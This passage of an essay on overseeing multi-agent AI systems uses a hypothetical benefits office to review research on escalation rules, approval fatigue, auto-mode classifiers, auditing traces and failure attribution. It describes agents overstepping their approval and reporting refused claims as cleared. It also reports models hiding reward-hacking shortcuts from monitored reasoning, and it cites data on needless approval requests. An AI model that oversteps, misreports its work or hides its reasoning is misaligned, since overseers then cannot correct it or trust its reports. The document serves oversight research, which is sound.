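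1. One agent reads the goal and the existing code and asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Each question comes with reasons for both answers and links to the relevant code.
2. The programmer answers, perhaps adding a comment that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either. The answer goes into a "Decision Bank", a list that the programmer can edit at any time. The programmer can also add decisions that the agent didn't ask about.
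3. A second agent turns each decision into a set of tests.
4. A third agent writes the feature and runs the tests, so that a failure points to a particular decision.

The researchers asked 14 programmers to build two features for this website, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code, both running the same model. Each task took 25 minutes. With Aporia, participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to an agent's questions and about three times as many decisions overall. They didn't report significantly more mental effort.

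Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described the rules they had built. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the program, compared with 4.7% for Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although the program let them open the papers' PDFs. Some participants who had used Claude Code began to doubt their design only when they had to describe it in the survey.

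Programs built with Aporia also contained fewer rules that participants failed to mention, an average of 1.71 compared with 2.57, but this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that Aporia helps people understand the decisions they know about is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reveals the ones they don't.

Most participants didn't always look closely at the tests, and one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Others found some questions irrelevant. The study was small, and Kasibatla and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with many open decisions. They don't claim the method suits small repairs. Aporia records only decisions that a test can check. For the upload page, it could record that the program must delete files 90 days after a claim closes, but not that the instructions should be easy for an anxious person to understand.

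An agent still chooses the questions in Aporia, so a choice it overlooks stays hidden unless the programmer thinks of it. The programmer answers the questions, but may have no more authority than the agent to decide how long the office keeps medical letters. The Decision Bank would at least let the programmer send that question to the director, who could answer it without reading any code.

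## Deciding when to come back to the human

Aporia asks its questions before the agents write any code, but some choices only appear once the work is under way, and an agent then has to decide whether to escalate them to the approver. Agents that escalate too often use up the approver's time, and the approver may stop reading the requests, while agents that escalate too rarely make decisions that belonged to the approver.

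### A rule for asking

A simple rule is that an agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the approver would choose differently from the agent, *L* is the loss if so, and *c* is the cost of interrupting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the director would reject an agent's choice, and a wrong choice would cost $2,000. Going ahead has an expected loss of $200. A question that takes ten minutes of the director's time at $90 an hour costs $15, so the agent should ask. With these amounts, asking is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.75%.

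The idea is older than AI agents. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), classic interfaces in which a person and a program share the initiative compared acting, asking and doing nothing in this way. The paper's version adds costs such as lost privacy and excludes some actions from the calculation. An agent that doesn't know whether it has authorisation may ask for it but may not act. The same rule should apply to reserved actions, however sure an agent is that the director will agree.

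As in the test for value-laden choices, the loss should include every claim the choice affects. If there is a 10% chance of disagreement and $2 at stake per claim, the expected loss is 20 cents for one claim and $1,000 for 5,000 claims.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how busy the approver is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase and sometimes lack a piece of information. An agent can search for it, continue with other work or ask the manager. A successful search leaves the manager more time for the other agents, so the best choice for one agent depends on what the others need. Searching helps when an agent lacks a fact, but the agent won't find a file that records how the director weighs a delay against a fraud.

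### When the agent gets the numbers wrong

Suppose the true figures are still 10% and $2,000, but the agent puts the chance of disagreement at 0.5%. It calculates an expected loss of $10 and doesn't ask. The same happens if it gets the chance right but puts the loss at $100, perhaps because it counts the office's costs but not the claimant's overdue rent. Either way, the director saves $15 and takes on an expected loss of $200.

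The agent can't easily catch this mistake, because whatever leads it to choose badly may also lead it to expect the human to agree. If it regards the order of claims as a technical matter, it will set *p* close to zero. The opposite mistake, asking a needless question, is cheaper at $15 each time, but a thousand such questions would cost $15,000.

A vague, cautious instruction can make agents ask more needless questions without making them noticeably safer. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested two small models whose standing instructions said "Some actions need approval." Replacing this with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval cut needless approval requests from 278 to 112 in 1,920 runs. Necessary requests barely changed, from 1,030 to 1,015, and unauthorised actions didn't change significantly.

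In a team, a subagent's question may also reach the coordinating agent but not the human. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) still recommends letting the coordinating agent decide which requests a human should see. This at least prevents eight subagents from asking the human director the same thing.

### Which failures users notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where agents had handled a task in ways their users didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, a scheme they call MANDATE. Taking a consequential action without asking made up 4.2% of the failures, and asking needlessly made up 1.2%. These figures reflect how often people complain about a failure, which may differ from how often it happens. The ranking on Reddit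 had almost no correlation with how many people in a follow-up study had experienced each kind of failure.

In that study, 73 experienced users each read about five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable they were. The more serious they considered a failure, the harder they generally expected it to be to notice (the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61 across categories). They rated failing to ask as both serious and hard to notice, while needless asking scored only 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness, one of the lowest ratings. This is some reason to prefer agents that ask slightly too often, although judging one unnecessary question is different from answering fifty. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and the study didn't test whether they would have noticed the failures.

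Interviews with developers suggest how failures get past people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with their agents and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched the agents at work. When reviewing, they took several shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
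- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Relying on the plan is risky because departing from the expected course of work was the third most common failure in MANDATE, at 11.5%. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one technology company, and they mostly delegated small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch.

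Watching the agents work is also hard. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, five agents exchange 90 messages, a log of 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Passi and Singh argue that to oversee a system effectively, people need to know enough about it, see its actions clearly enough, have real control over it and be able to step in on time. Companies tend to offer the last of these, for example with a pause button, but that doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it.

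### Two readings of the approval rate

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Ji and colleagues cite an older figure of 93%. When Claude presents whole plans, however, users reject 39% of them.

One reading is that people approve the prompts without much thought, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The approval rate alone can't prove this, because if 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will also approve 97. To test it more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding job and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had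 little to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. Still, the decline over a session suggests that each needless prompt makes the next one less useful.

The other reading is that users have learned when they can trust the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic found new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The high rejection rate for plans also fits, since people evidently read at least some of them.

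I think both readings are partly right. Experienced users probably have good reasons to trust the agent with routine commands. But they can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and the MANDATE ratings suggest that the worst problems are hard to see.

Fatigue also changes the rule for asking. A question prevents a loss only if the approver spots the problem when asked. If *q* is the chance of that, the agent should ask when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*. With the testers' average of 13.6%, the $200 question is worth about $27, still more than its $15 cost. At 5% it is worth $10, less than it costs. The director might do far better than the testers, but will probably do worse than usual right after approving 50 routine requests.

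Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks the risky ones. It began making this mode the default in August 2026. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but the gap in the controlled test is very large.

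The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Paying the easiest claims first is none of these, so automatic review won't identify value-laden choices like this one, though it could leave the director more attention for them.

### What oversight does to the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse over time: "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when they have to take over. A director who hasn't decided a claim for two years may no longer be able to tell a good refusal from a bad one.

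They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly will teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

This position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and the loop it describes is a prediction. The evidence that people tire within a session is stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents damages their skills over time. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan already running.

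Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies that an office could adopt whether or not the long-term prediction is right. The director could decide some claims each month without AI, hand over to a colleague before getting tired, and have someone plant a few wrong refusals in the batches to see whether the director catches them. They also warn that measuring reviewers like this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate performance.

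### Check-ins that adapt to the approver

The right number of questions varies from one approver to another. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, present a coding agent that learns from its user when to ask. When it wants to change a file, its software first checks the user's hard limits, such as a ban on editing a certain folder. A statistical model then scores the change from 0 to 1, using 13 features that include its size, its effect on security and how often the user has approved or rejected similar changes. In the researchers' demonstration, the score led to one of three outcomes:

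- Above 0.90, Hedwig made the change without mentioning it until the final summary.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it made the change and flagged it for later inspection.
- Below 0.20, it stopped and asked.

Each answer from the user adjusts the model. After three rejections on one file, the agent checks more closely there, and after five approvals on another, it asks fewer questions. The user can also withdraw trust on one subject without resetting everything else.

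Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented developers on two small tasks, which involved 11 changes in total. For a cautious developer, a language model judged that four changes required asking the developer. Hedwig asked six questions and covered all four changes. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about two and missed the other two. For a permissive developer, no questions were necessary, but Hedwig asked four, while Claude Code asked none. Each condition ran only once, and Hedwig had already trained on the invented developers' past decisions, so the test is better evidence of how Hedwig works than of how well it performs.

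The main danger is that Hedwig learns from approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If a tired director approved 40 batches of refusals without reading them, a system like Hedwig could learn to stop asking about refusals. Hedwig also records how carefully the user reviews changes, which might reduce the problem.

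*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers a better reason to relax approval, namely that the agents have proved reliable. The benefits office would give agents more freedom after someone had checked a sample of their decisions and found few mistakes. Refusals should stay reserved for a human however well the agents do, unless the director expressly decides otherwise.

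### What a request should show

A permission prompt usually shows a tool call, but as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A call to move 400 claims to a queue called "awaiting documents" looks like filing. To judge it, the director needs to know who the 400 people are, how long they would wait and what else the agents could do.

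Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests make the consequences clear and show whether the user can reverse them. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to move the claims to one queue might delay them in another.

For the 400 claims, a better request might read:

> 400 claimants are paid in cash and have no payslips, and your approval doesn't say what we should accept instead. About 6 of the claims are probably fraudulent, and 150 of the claimants have no other income. Option A is to write to the employers first. All 400 people would wait about three weeks, and we would probably catch most of the fraud. Option B is to accept a signed statement and pay now. Nobody would wait, but we would probably pay about 6 fraudulent claims of $900 each, which would be hard to recover. Option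 C is to pay the 150 people with no other income now and write to the employers of the other 250. We would probably pay about 2 fraudulent claims. You can also reject all three. We will work on other claims until you answer. Ten of the files are attached.

This request includes the effect of each option, the alternatives and the people affected, so the director can answer it in a few minutes. It leaves out the agents' recommendation, which might sway the director. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the AI's. The agents could still influence the answer through their estimates, which Aghion and Tirole call soft information, so the director needs the attached files to check them.

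Better requests alone may not make people read more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, only hypothesizes that previewing an action's effects improves decisions and doesn't just make people more confident.

### Goal, plan, action or exception

The director could approve the goal, the plan, each action or only the exceptions, meaning the cases that agents bring back because the approval doesn't settle them. To compare the costs, suppose the goal takes an hour to approve and the plan half an hour. Each of the 10,000 claims needs five tool calls, which take the director ten seconds each to approve, and the agents raise 40 exceptions at ten minutes each. At $90 an hour, the costs are:

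| What the director approves | What this can catch | What can get past it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | Wrong priorities and missing limits | Choices that nobody foresaw | 1 hour, $90 |
| The plan | A misunderstood goal or an unfair order of claims | Departures from the plan and choices that come up later | 30 minutes, $45 |
| Each action | A visibly wrong payment or letter | Patterns across many claims, and anything approved unread | 139 hours, $12,500 |
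| Each exception | Hard cases and conflicts between instructions | Choices that the agents don't recognise as exceptions | 6.7 hours, $600 |

Approving each action takes by far the most human effort, and it is a poor way to find value-laden choices. For example, every payment can look correct on its own even when the order of payments is unfair. Reviewing the plan is probably the way to find such a choice with the least effort.

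But rules written in advance can't fully replace approval during the run. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. But people had explicitly approved most of the overreach during the run, so asking them more often might not have prevented it.

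The director would therefore do best to read the goal and the plan closely, leave routine actions to software that blocks reserved ones, and answer the exceptions. But the director would still not see choices that no agent recognises as exceptions. Passi and Singh describe an agent in a biology lab that had to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. The result happened to be close enough to pass, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

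The benefits office could catch some choices of this kind by stopping the agents after the first 500 claims, even if they have no questions. The director could then see who has received money and who is still waiting before the agents decide the other 9,500 claims.

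## Auditing the run for value judgements

Pausing the agents after 500 claims, or reviewing their work at the end, only helps if somebody can tell what the agents decided. The payment records show who has received money, but not that a subagent treated a missing payslip as suspicious, or that the coordinating agent told it to. An auditor, perhaps a caseworker from another team, has to find such choices in the trace.

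Most research on traces is about why runs fail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, defines failure attribution as identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure, so it applies only to runs that went wrong. A run that pays thousands of honest people and stops most frauds would count as a success, no matter who had to wait. A limited search of the literature found no validated test for hidden value judgements in a run like that. The procedure here is therefore a proposal, although researchers have tried several of its parts separately.

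### Seven steps and the records they need

| Step | What the auditor does | Records needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rebuilds the tree of handoffs, from the director down to the last subagent | Sender, receiver, time and full text of every handoff |
| 2 | Compares each handoff with the approval and lists what it added, dropped or reworded | The approval, the accepted plan and the director's later answers, all dated |
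| 3 | Extracts the choices, including defaults and things the agents didn't do | Each agent's complete input, standing instructions, available tools, tool calls and results |
| 4 | Marks the value-laden choices | Laws and office rules, and the claims that each choice affected |
| 5 | Reruns the task with one instruction, allocation or model changed | The starting data, model versions, settings and test copies of the tools |
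| 6 | Compares outcomes across groups of claimants | The result and dates of each claim, claimants' circumstances, and later findings of fraud |
| 7 | Puts the choices that matter to the director | Who made each choice, and what the director answered |

The office has to arrange these records before the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they help an investigation. The study collected 220 failed runs, with every agent's full input and output, the tool calls, and each system's prompts, tools and design. With all these records, an automated investigator named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system information, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

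People need to see the agents' inputs too. Chen and colleagues studied an older collection of 184 failed runs that kept only what the agents wrote, and found that in at least 21% of them a developer couldn't reliably say what had gone wrong. In the benefits office, a subagent's note "held, needs review" tells an auditor little unless the auditor can also read the handoff the subagent was following.

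The log should also make sense to someone who knows about benefits but not about software. In *Making Software Meaningful*, Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) point out that logged events often don't correspond in any simple way to what users did. They propose using the same named actions on the screen, in the code and in the log. An entry such as "status 3, record 4117" would then become "held claim 4117, no payslip", which a caseworker can understand.

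### From the handoffs to a list of choices

Suppose the agents have finished the backlog under the director's original one-sentence goal. The coordinating agent gave each subagent 1,250 claims and this handoff: "Pay the clear ones first. Flag anything suspicious, including missing documents, and set it aside." The second step of the audit would find four changes:

| Approval | Handoff | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
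| "as fast as possible" | "Pay the clear ones first" | Reworded, so that speed means starting with easy claims |
| "without paying fraudulent ones" | "Flag anything suspicious" | Reworded, from fraud to suspicion |
| Nothing | "including missing documents" | Added |
| "clear the backlog" | "set it aside" | Dropped, because no agent has to come back to these claims |

A language model could draw up this table, but the auditor should still read the coordinating agent's eight handoffs in full. Reading them takes minutes, and a model can miss a limit that was lost in a handoff, as the judge in MasDrift sometimes did.

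For the third step, the auditor can borrow a scheme from *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents' values that divides behaviour into what an agent attends to, how it interprets the evidence and what it then does. A subagent in the benefits office chooses which records to open, decides what an unclear letter means, and pays or holds the claim. An auditor who looked only at the final action would miss most of the discretion. Each choice on the auditor's list should come with a quotation from the trace, as the labels on the sepsis teams' transcripts did, so that somebody else can check it.

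When the agents skip a step, the trace contains no passage about it for the auditor to quote. The auditor can find some of these omissions by listing, before opening the trace, the steps a careful caseworker would have taken, and then counting how often the agents took each one. For example, 400 claimants are paid in cash and have no payslips. If a search of the tool calls finds no letters to their employers, the agents left out a step that might have settled those claims.

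Auditors have good reason to look for omissions. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models simple requests with unstated needs, such as privacy or accessibility, that the agent could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Privacy deserves particular attention because all 14 models placed it among the lowest three of 14 everyday values in the tests by Dong and colleagues, which forced agents to favour one value over another.

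Defaults are easier to find because they leave a pattern. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that when no preferences were stated, agents operating websites relied on prices and ratings and tended to buy cheaper products. Similarly, a subagent that sees an estimated processing time for each claim might sort the claims by that number.

The fourth step is to apply the test for value-laden choices to the list. If an AI agent helps with this, it should preferably run on a different model from the agents under audit. A copy of the same model may well classify the order of claims as technical for the same reason the coordinating agent did.

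### What a cut-off implies

Suppose the trace shows that the subagents paid nearly every claim they had given a probability of fraud below 20%, and held nearly every claim above it. The director never chose that figure, but the auditor can work out what it amounts to. The earlier formula turned the harm of each mistake into a cut-off, and it also works backwards. With *D* for the harm of holding back an honest claim, *F* for the harm of paying a fraudulent one and *p* for the cut-off,

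*D* / *F* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

At a cut-off of 0.2, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, so the agents treated delaying an honest claimant as a quarter as bad as missing a fraud. At a cut-off of 0.5, they would have treated the two errors as equally bad.

The director will find the ratio easier to judge alongside the number of people it affects. Suppose 600 claims fell between 20% and 50%, with an average probability of 30%. By holding them, the agents stopped about 180 fraudulent payments and delayed about 420 honest people. If a delay is a quarter as bad as a missed fraud, those 420 delays are as bad as 105 missed frauds, so holding the claims was right. If the two are equally bad, the office should have paid all 600.

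The ratio describes the cut-off, and the agents may never have calculated it. It also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If only 5% of the claims marked 20% turn out to be fraudulent, the agents in effect treated a delay as one nineteenth as bad as a missed fraud. The ratio depends on what a flag does, too. If a flag only prompts a five-minute second look, *D* is tiny and a low cut-off makes sense.

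An average can hide differences between subagents. One might switch from paying to holding at 10% and another at 40%, so the ratio would be one ninth for some claimants and two thirds for others. The auditor should therefore look for the cut-off in each subagent's work separately.

If the subagents wrote only "suspicious" and no number, the auditor can have a caseworker investigate some of the held claims to estimate the cut-off. The weakest cases they held are a better guide than the overall share of frauds, which includes the obvious cases. If 60% of held claims are fraudulent, the agents may still have held any claim with more than a 20% chance of fraud.

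### Which choices to read

A run of this size contains more choices than anyone can examine. Suppose the list has 2,000 entries, five of them matter, and the auditor has time for 100. A random sample has a 95% chance of missing any given important choice, and about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of missing all five. The auditor would have to examine about 900 choices for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, and about 1,980 for the same chance of finding them all.

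The auditor therefore has to sample choices according to their consequences. The auditor can rank them by how many claims they affected and how much each claimant could lose, using the office's payment records rather than the agents' own labels. Suppose 60 choices affected more than 100 claims each, and four of the five important ones are among them. By reading all 60, the auditor is sure to see those four. The auditor then has time to read 40 of the other 1,940 choices, picked at random, with only a 2% chance of finding the fifth.

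That random part is still worth keeping as a check on the ranking. If several of the 40 turn out to matter, the ranking is wrong and the auditor should redo it. Some choices belong near the top even though they affect only one person, such as a decision to hold the claim of someone about to be evicted.

### Running it again with one change

An auditor who reads the handoffs can see that missing documents were labelled suspicious in one of them, but not how much difference the phrase made. To find out, the auditor can remove the phrase and run the agents again on a copy of the records as they were at the start, using a payment tool that only logs payments.

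Agents don't do exactly the same thing twice, so the auditor also needs several runs with nothing changed. Suppose the office has since investigated a group of claimants who are paid in cash and found them honest. The auditor runs each version five times on their claims, with these invented results:

| What changed | Share of these honest claimants held |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20–24% |
| Handoff no longer mentions missing documents | 6–9% |
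| Two subagents swapped batches | 19–25% |
| Stronger model throughout | 14–18% |

The phrase in the handoff made the largest difference, the model made some, and it hardly mattered which subagent got which batch.

Researchers have used similar methods. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) tested six models on 30 everyday tasks, such as suggesting recipes, with each model completing each task 100 times. On every task, at least some models differed significantly from people in choices the instructions left open. All six models are old, but the method still works. If agents start with the simple claims in 97 of 100 reruns, that order is a default rather than chance. *ValueFlow* (2026) tracks how a change in one agent's values spreads through a team, using each agent's answers to ten yes-or-no questions about a value. The benefits office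 could instead count held claims, which matter more to claimants than an agent's answers.

An auditor who changes one thing at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Dong and colleagues found that moving GPT-5.4 from a basic harness (the software that runs an agent's tool calls) to Codex more than doubled its score for discomfort with ambiguity. The same move lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness but raised another model's, Kimi K2.5. Auditors should therefore not assume that a change tested with one model will have the same effect with another.

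### Comparing groups of claimants

A list of the people whose claims were held can hide differences in how often the agents held each group's claims. Suppose later checks show that the agents held the claims of 200 of 5,000 honest claimants with regular wages and 88 of 400 honest claimants paid in cash. Wage earners make up most of the list, but the agents held the claims of 4% of the honest wage earners and 22% of the honest claimants paid in cash.

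Honest claimants are the right people to compare, because a group with more fraud should have more claims on hold. But the office learns who was honest only by investigating. It also has to check a random sample of the claims it paid, or it will find the honest claims the agents held but miss the fraudulent ones they paid. And it may have no record of some characteristics, such as a claimant's first language. The auditor could then use an indirect sign, such as a request for an interpreter, though this will miss some people.

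In a small group, a high rate can arise by chance. If the agents held claims from 3 of 12 honest blind claimants, the rate would be 25%. But even if they held an average of 10% in every group, they would hold three or more out of 12 about 11% of the time. The auditor could read those three files individually or rerun the agents on similar claims.

A real difference isn't necessarily unfair. In the rewritten approval, for example, the director deliberately uses a higher cut-off for people with no other income. The comparison shows which group a rule disadvantages, and the director can then decide whether that is acceptable.

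### Tracing an outcome back to a step

Once the auditor knows that people paid in cash did badly, software might help find the step responsible. Researchers have worked on this since 2025, when Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined. AgenTracer, a small model, followed later that year. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it was trained on 2,500 failed runs in which the mistaken step was already marked.

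Current general-purpose models are better at naming the agent than the step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on Who&When, whose short traces average 9 steps and whose long ones average 29:

| Model | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
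| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long traces, so the gap between the two Opus models in the last column is a single trace. Still, no model found the right step in even 40% of the long traces, and a 29-step trace is very short compared with a run that processes 10,000 claims.

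Some specialised methods locate mistakes better than prompting a model does. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) gives each step an error score without having a language model write out its reasoning. On Who&When, it located steps more accurately than the language-model methods in the comparison and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of small models. With one Qwen model, the best prompt found the right step in 14.3% of short traces and a probe found it in 47.6%. They conclude that models contain information about the mistake that doesn't reach their answers. But probes are trained on traces with known mistakes, which may explain part of their advantage. They also require access to a model's internal activity, which an office that rents a model from a supplier doesn't have.

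An outcome may also have no single responsible step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it would have changed the result, and notes that several steps can qualify. In the benefits office, the coordinating agent wrote the phrase about missing documents, the subagents followed it, and a checking agent might have passed their work. Correcting any of these steps would have helped the claimants. Chen and colleagues assign such a failure to the checker if catching it was the checker's job. That is useful for repairing a system, but an auditor looking for value judgements should list all three steps. *ASCon* (2026) is closer to what the auditor needs, because it allows for several faulty agents and identifies the kind of fault.

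People don't fully agree on these questions either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step before they discussed the uncertain cases.

To use any of these tools on a successful run, the auditor would have to present an outcome as the failure, such as the 22% of honest cash-paid claimants on hold. The studies above did not measure accuracy for this use, and it will probably be lower because a value judgement has no correct answer to give the investigator. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the investigator normally had the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and from 30.3% to 26.1% for identifying the step.

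When Chen and colleagues let the investigator rerun a system from a suspected step, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, but it supports using software to suggest suspect steps and then testing them with experiments.

### Reading values from transcripts

Software can also look for values without starting from a bad outcome. *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a language model to extract the values that an AI assistant expressed in real conversations. Human annotators agreed with 98.8% (±3.3 points) of its results for the assistant's values and 93.8% for the users' values. However, they were checking lists the model had already made, which is easier than producing matching lists independently. The study also covered only chats, where values tend to appear in words.

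Values appear in agents' actions. For each of its 4,335 tasks, Agent-ValueBench has two example solutions, one for each of two conflicting values, and a list of things to look for in the agent's behaviour. A language model scores the run against criteria that psychologists have checked and corrected. But the two values are chosen before the run, so the scorer is told to look for loyalty and fairness, for example. An auditor of the benefits office doesn't know in advance which values are in conflict, and would spend most of the audit finding out.

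The values expressed in a text may not be the agent's own. *Values in the Wild* gives the example of a user who asks for a prayer. The assistant's answer expresses religious devotion, but this is little evidence of the assistant's own values. Similarly, a subagent that writes a stern letter to a claimant may be copying the office's template, in which case whoever wrote the template made the value judgement.

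### Why the agents' reasons are weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but an auditor may not find the value judgements there, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's October safety report on that model, describes a small training run in which this happened. The concern was reward hacking, or earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its results. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of the shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by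 the end.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the pressure on the reasoning probably made the model mention them less in the other run.

The run wasn't part of any model that Google released, but similar accidents have affected released models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning was free of this kind of training pressure, although the exposure doesn't show that Mythos Preview conceals anything.

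An agent's actions can also fail to match its stated reasons without any such accident. In the study of agents on websites, agents instructed to favour a value such as sustainability often named it in their reasoning and identified the products that fitted it, but didn't consistently act on it. A subagent could write that claimants in hardship should come first and then pay the easy claims first.

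The written reasoning is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, accepts that it doesn't represent everything a model computes, but argues that what matters more is whether people can use it to spot particular kinds of behaviour, and that it has already helped detect reward hacking. If a subagent writes "paid in cash, so probably hiding income", the auditor has an excellent lead and can test it with a rerun. An auditor who finds no such remark has learned very little and should still compare the groups.

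### Returning the choices to the director

After these steps, the list of 2,000 choices may have shrunk to a handful. The auditor can present each one to the director in much the same form as a good request during the run. The office should then keep a record of who decided what:

| Choice | Who made it | Basis in the approval | Director's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay the simple claims first | Coordinating agent, in the handoffs | "As fast as possible", which fits several orders | Accepted on 4 December |
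| Treat missing documents as suspicious | Coordinating agent, in the handoffs | None | Rejected on 4 December; reopen the held claims |
| Hold claims above 20% | Subagents, without an instruction | None | Changed to 50% on 4 December |
| Don't write to employers | No agent recorded a decision | None | Not yet answered |

The dates matter because if the file says only "approved by the director", a later reader will think that the director chose to pay simple claims first, when the director learned of it only after the agents had finished. The third column also matters because it separates an agent's reading of a vague phrase from a rule that the agent introduced itself.

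Auditing after 500 claims instead of 10,000 would let the director's answers apply to the other 9,500. The first two steps would take no longer, because the handoffs are the same at either point. The comparison of groups would be weaker, since the first 500 claims would include only about 20 people who are paid in cash. The office could read the handoffs at the pause and compare the groups later, when more claims are finished.

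## Who answers for a choice that nobody approved

An audit can show which agent made a choice, but somebody still has to answer for the harm. Suppose the agents worked under the director's original one-sentence goal, and the auditor finds that they refused 900 claims for missing documents without first writing to the claimants. A refused claim counts as closed, so the final summary listed all 10,000 claims as cleared, and the director accepted it without knowing about the refusals.

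The law of agency, which governs how one person acts for another, is a natural place to start because courts have long dealt with people who do more than they were asked to.

### Authority between people

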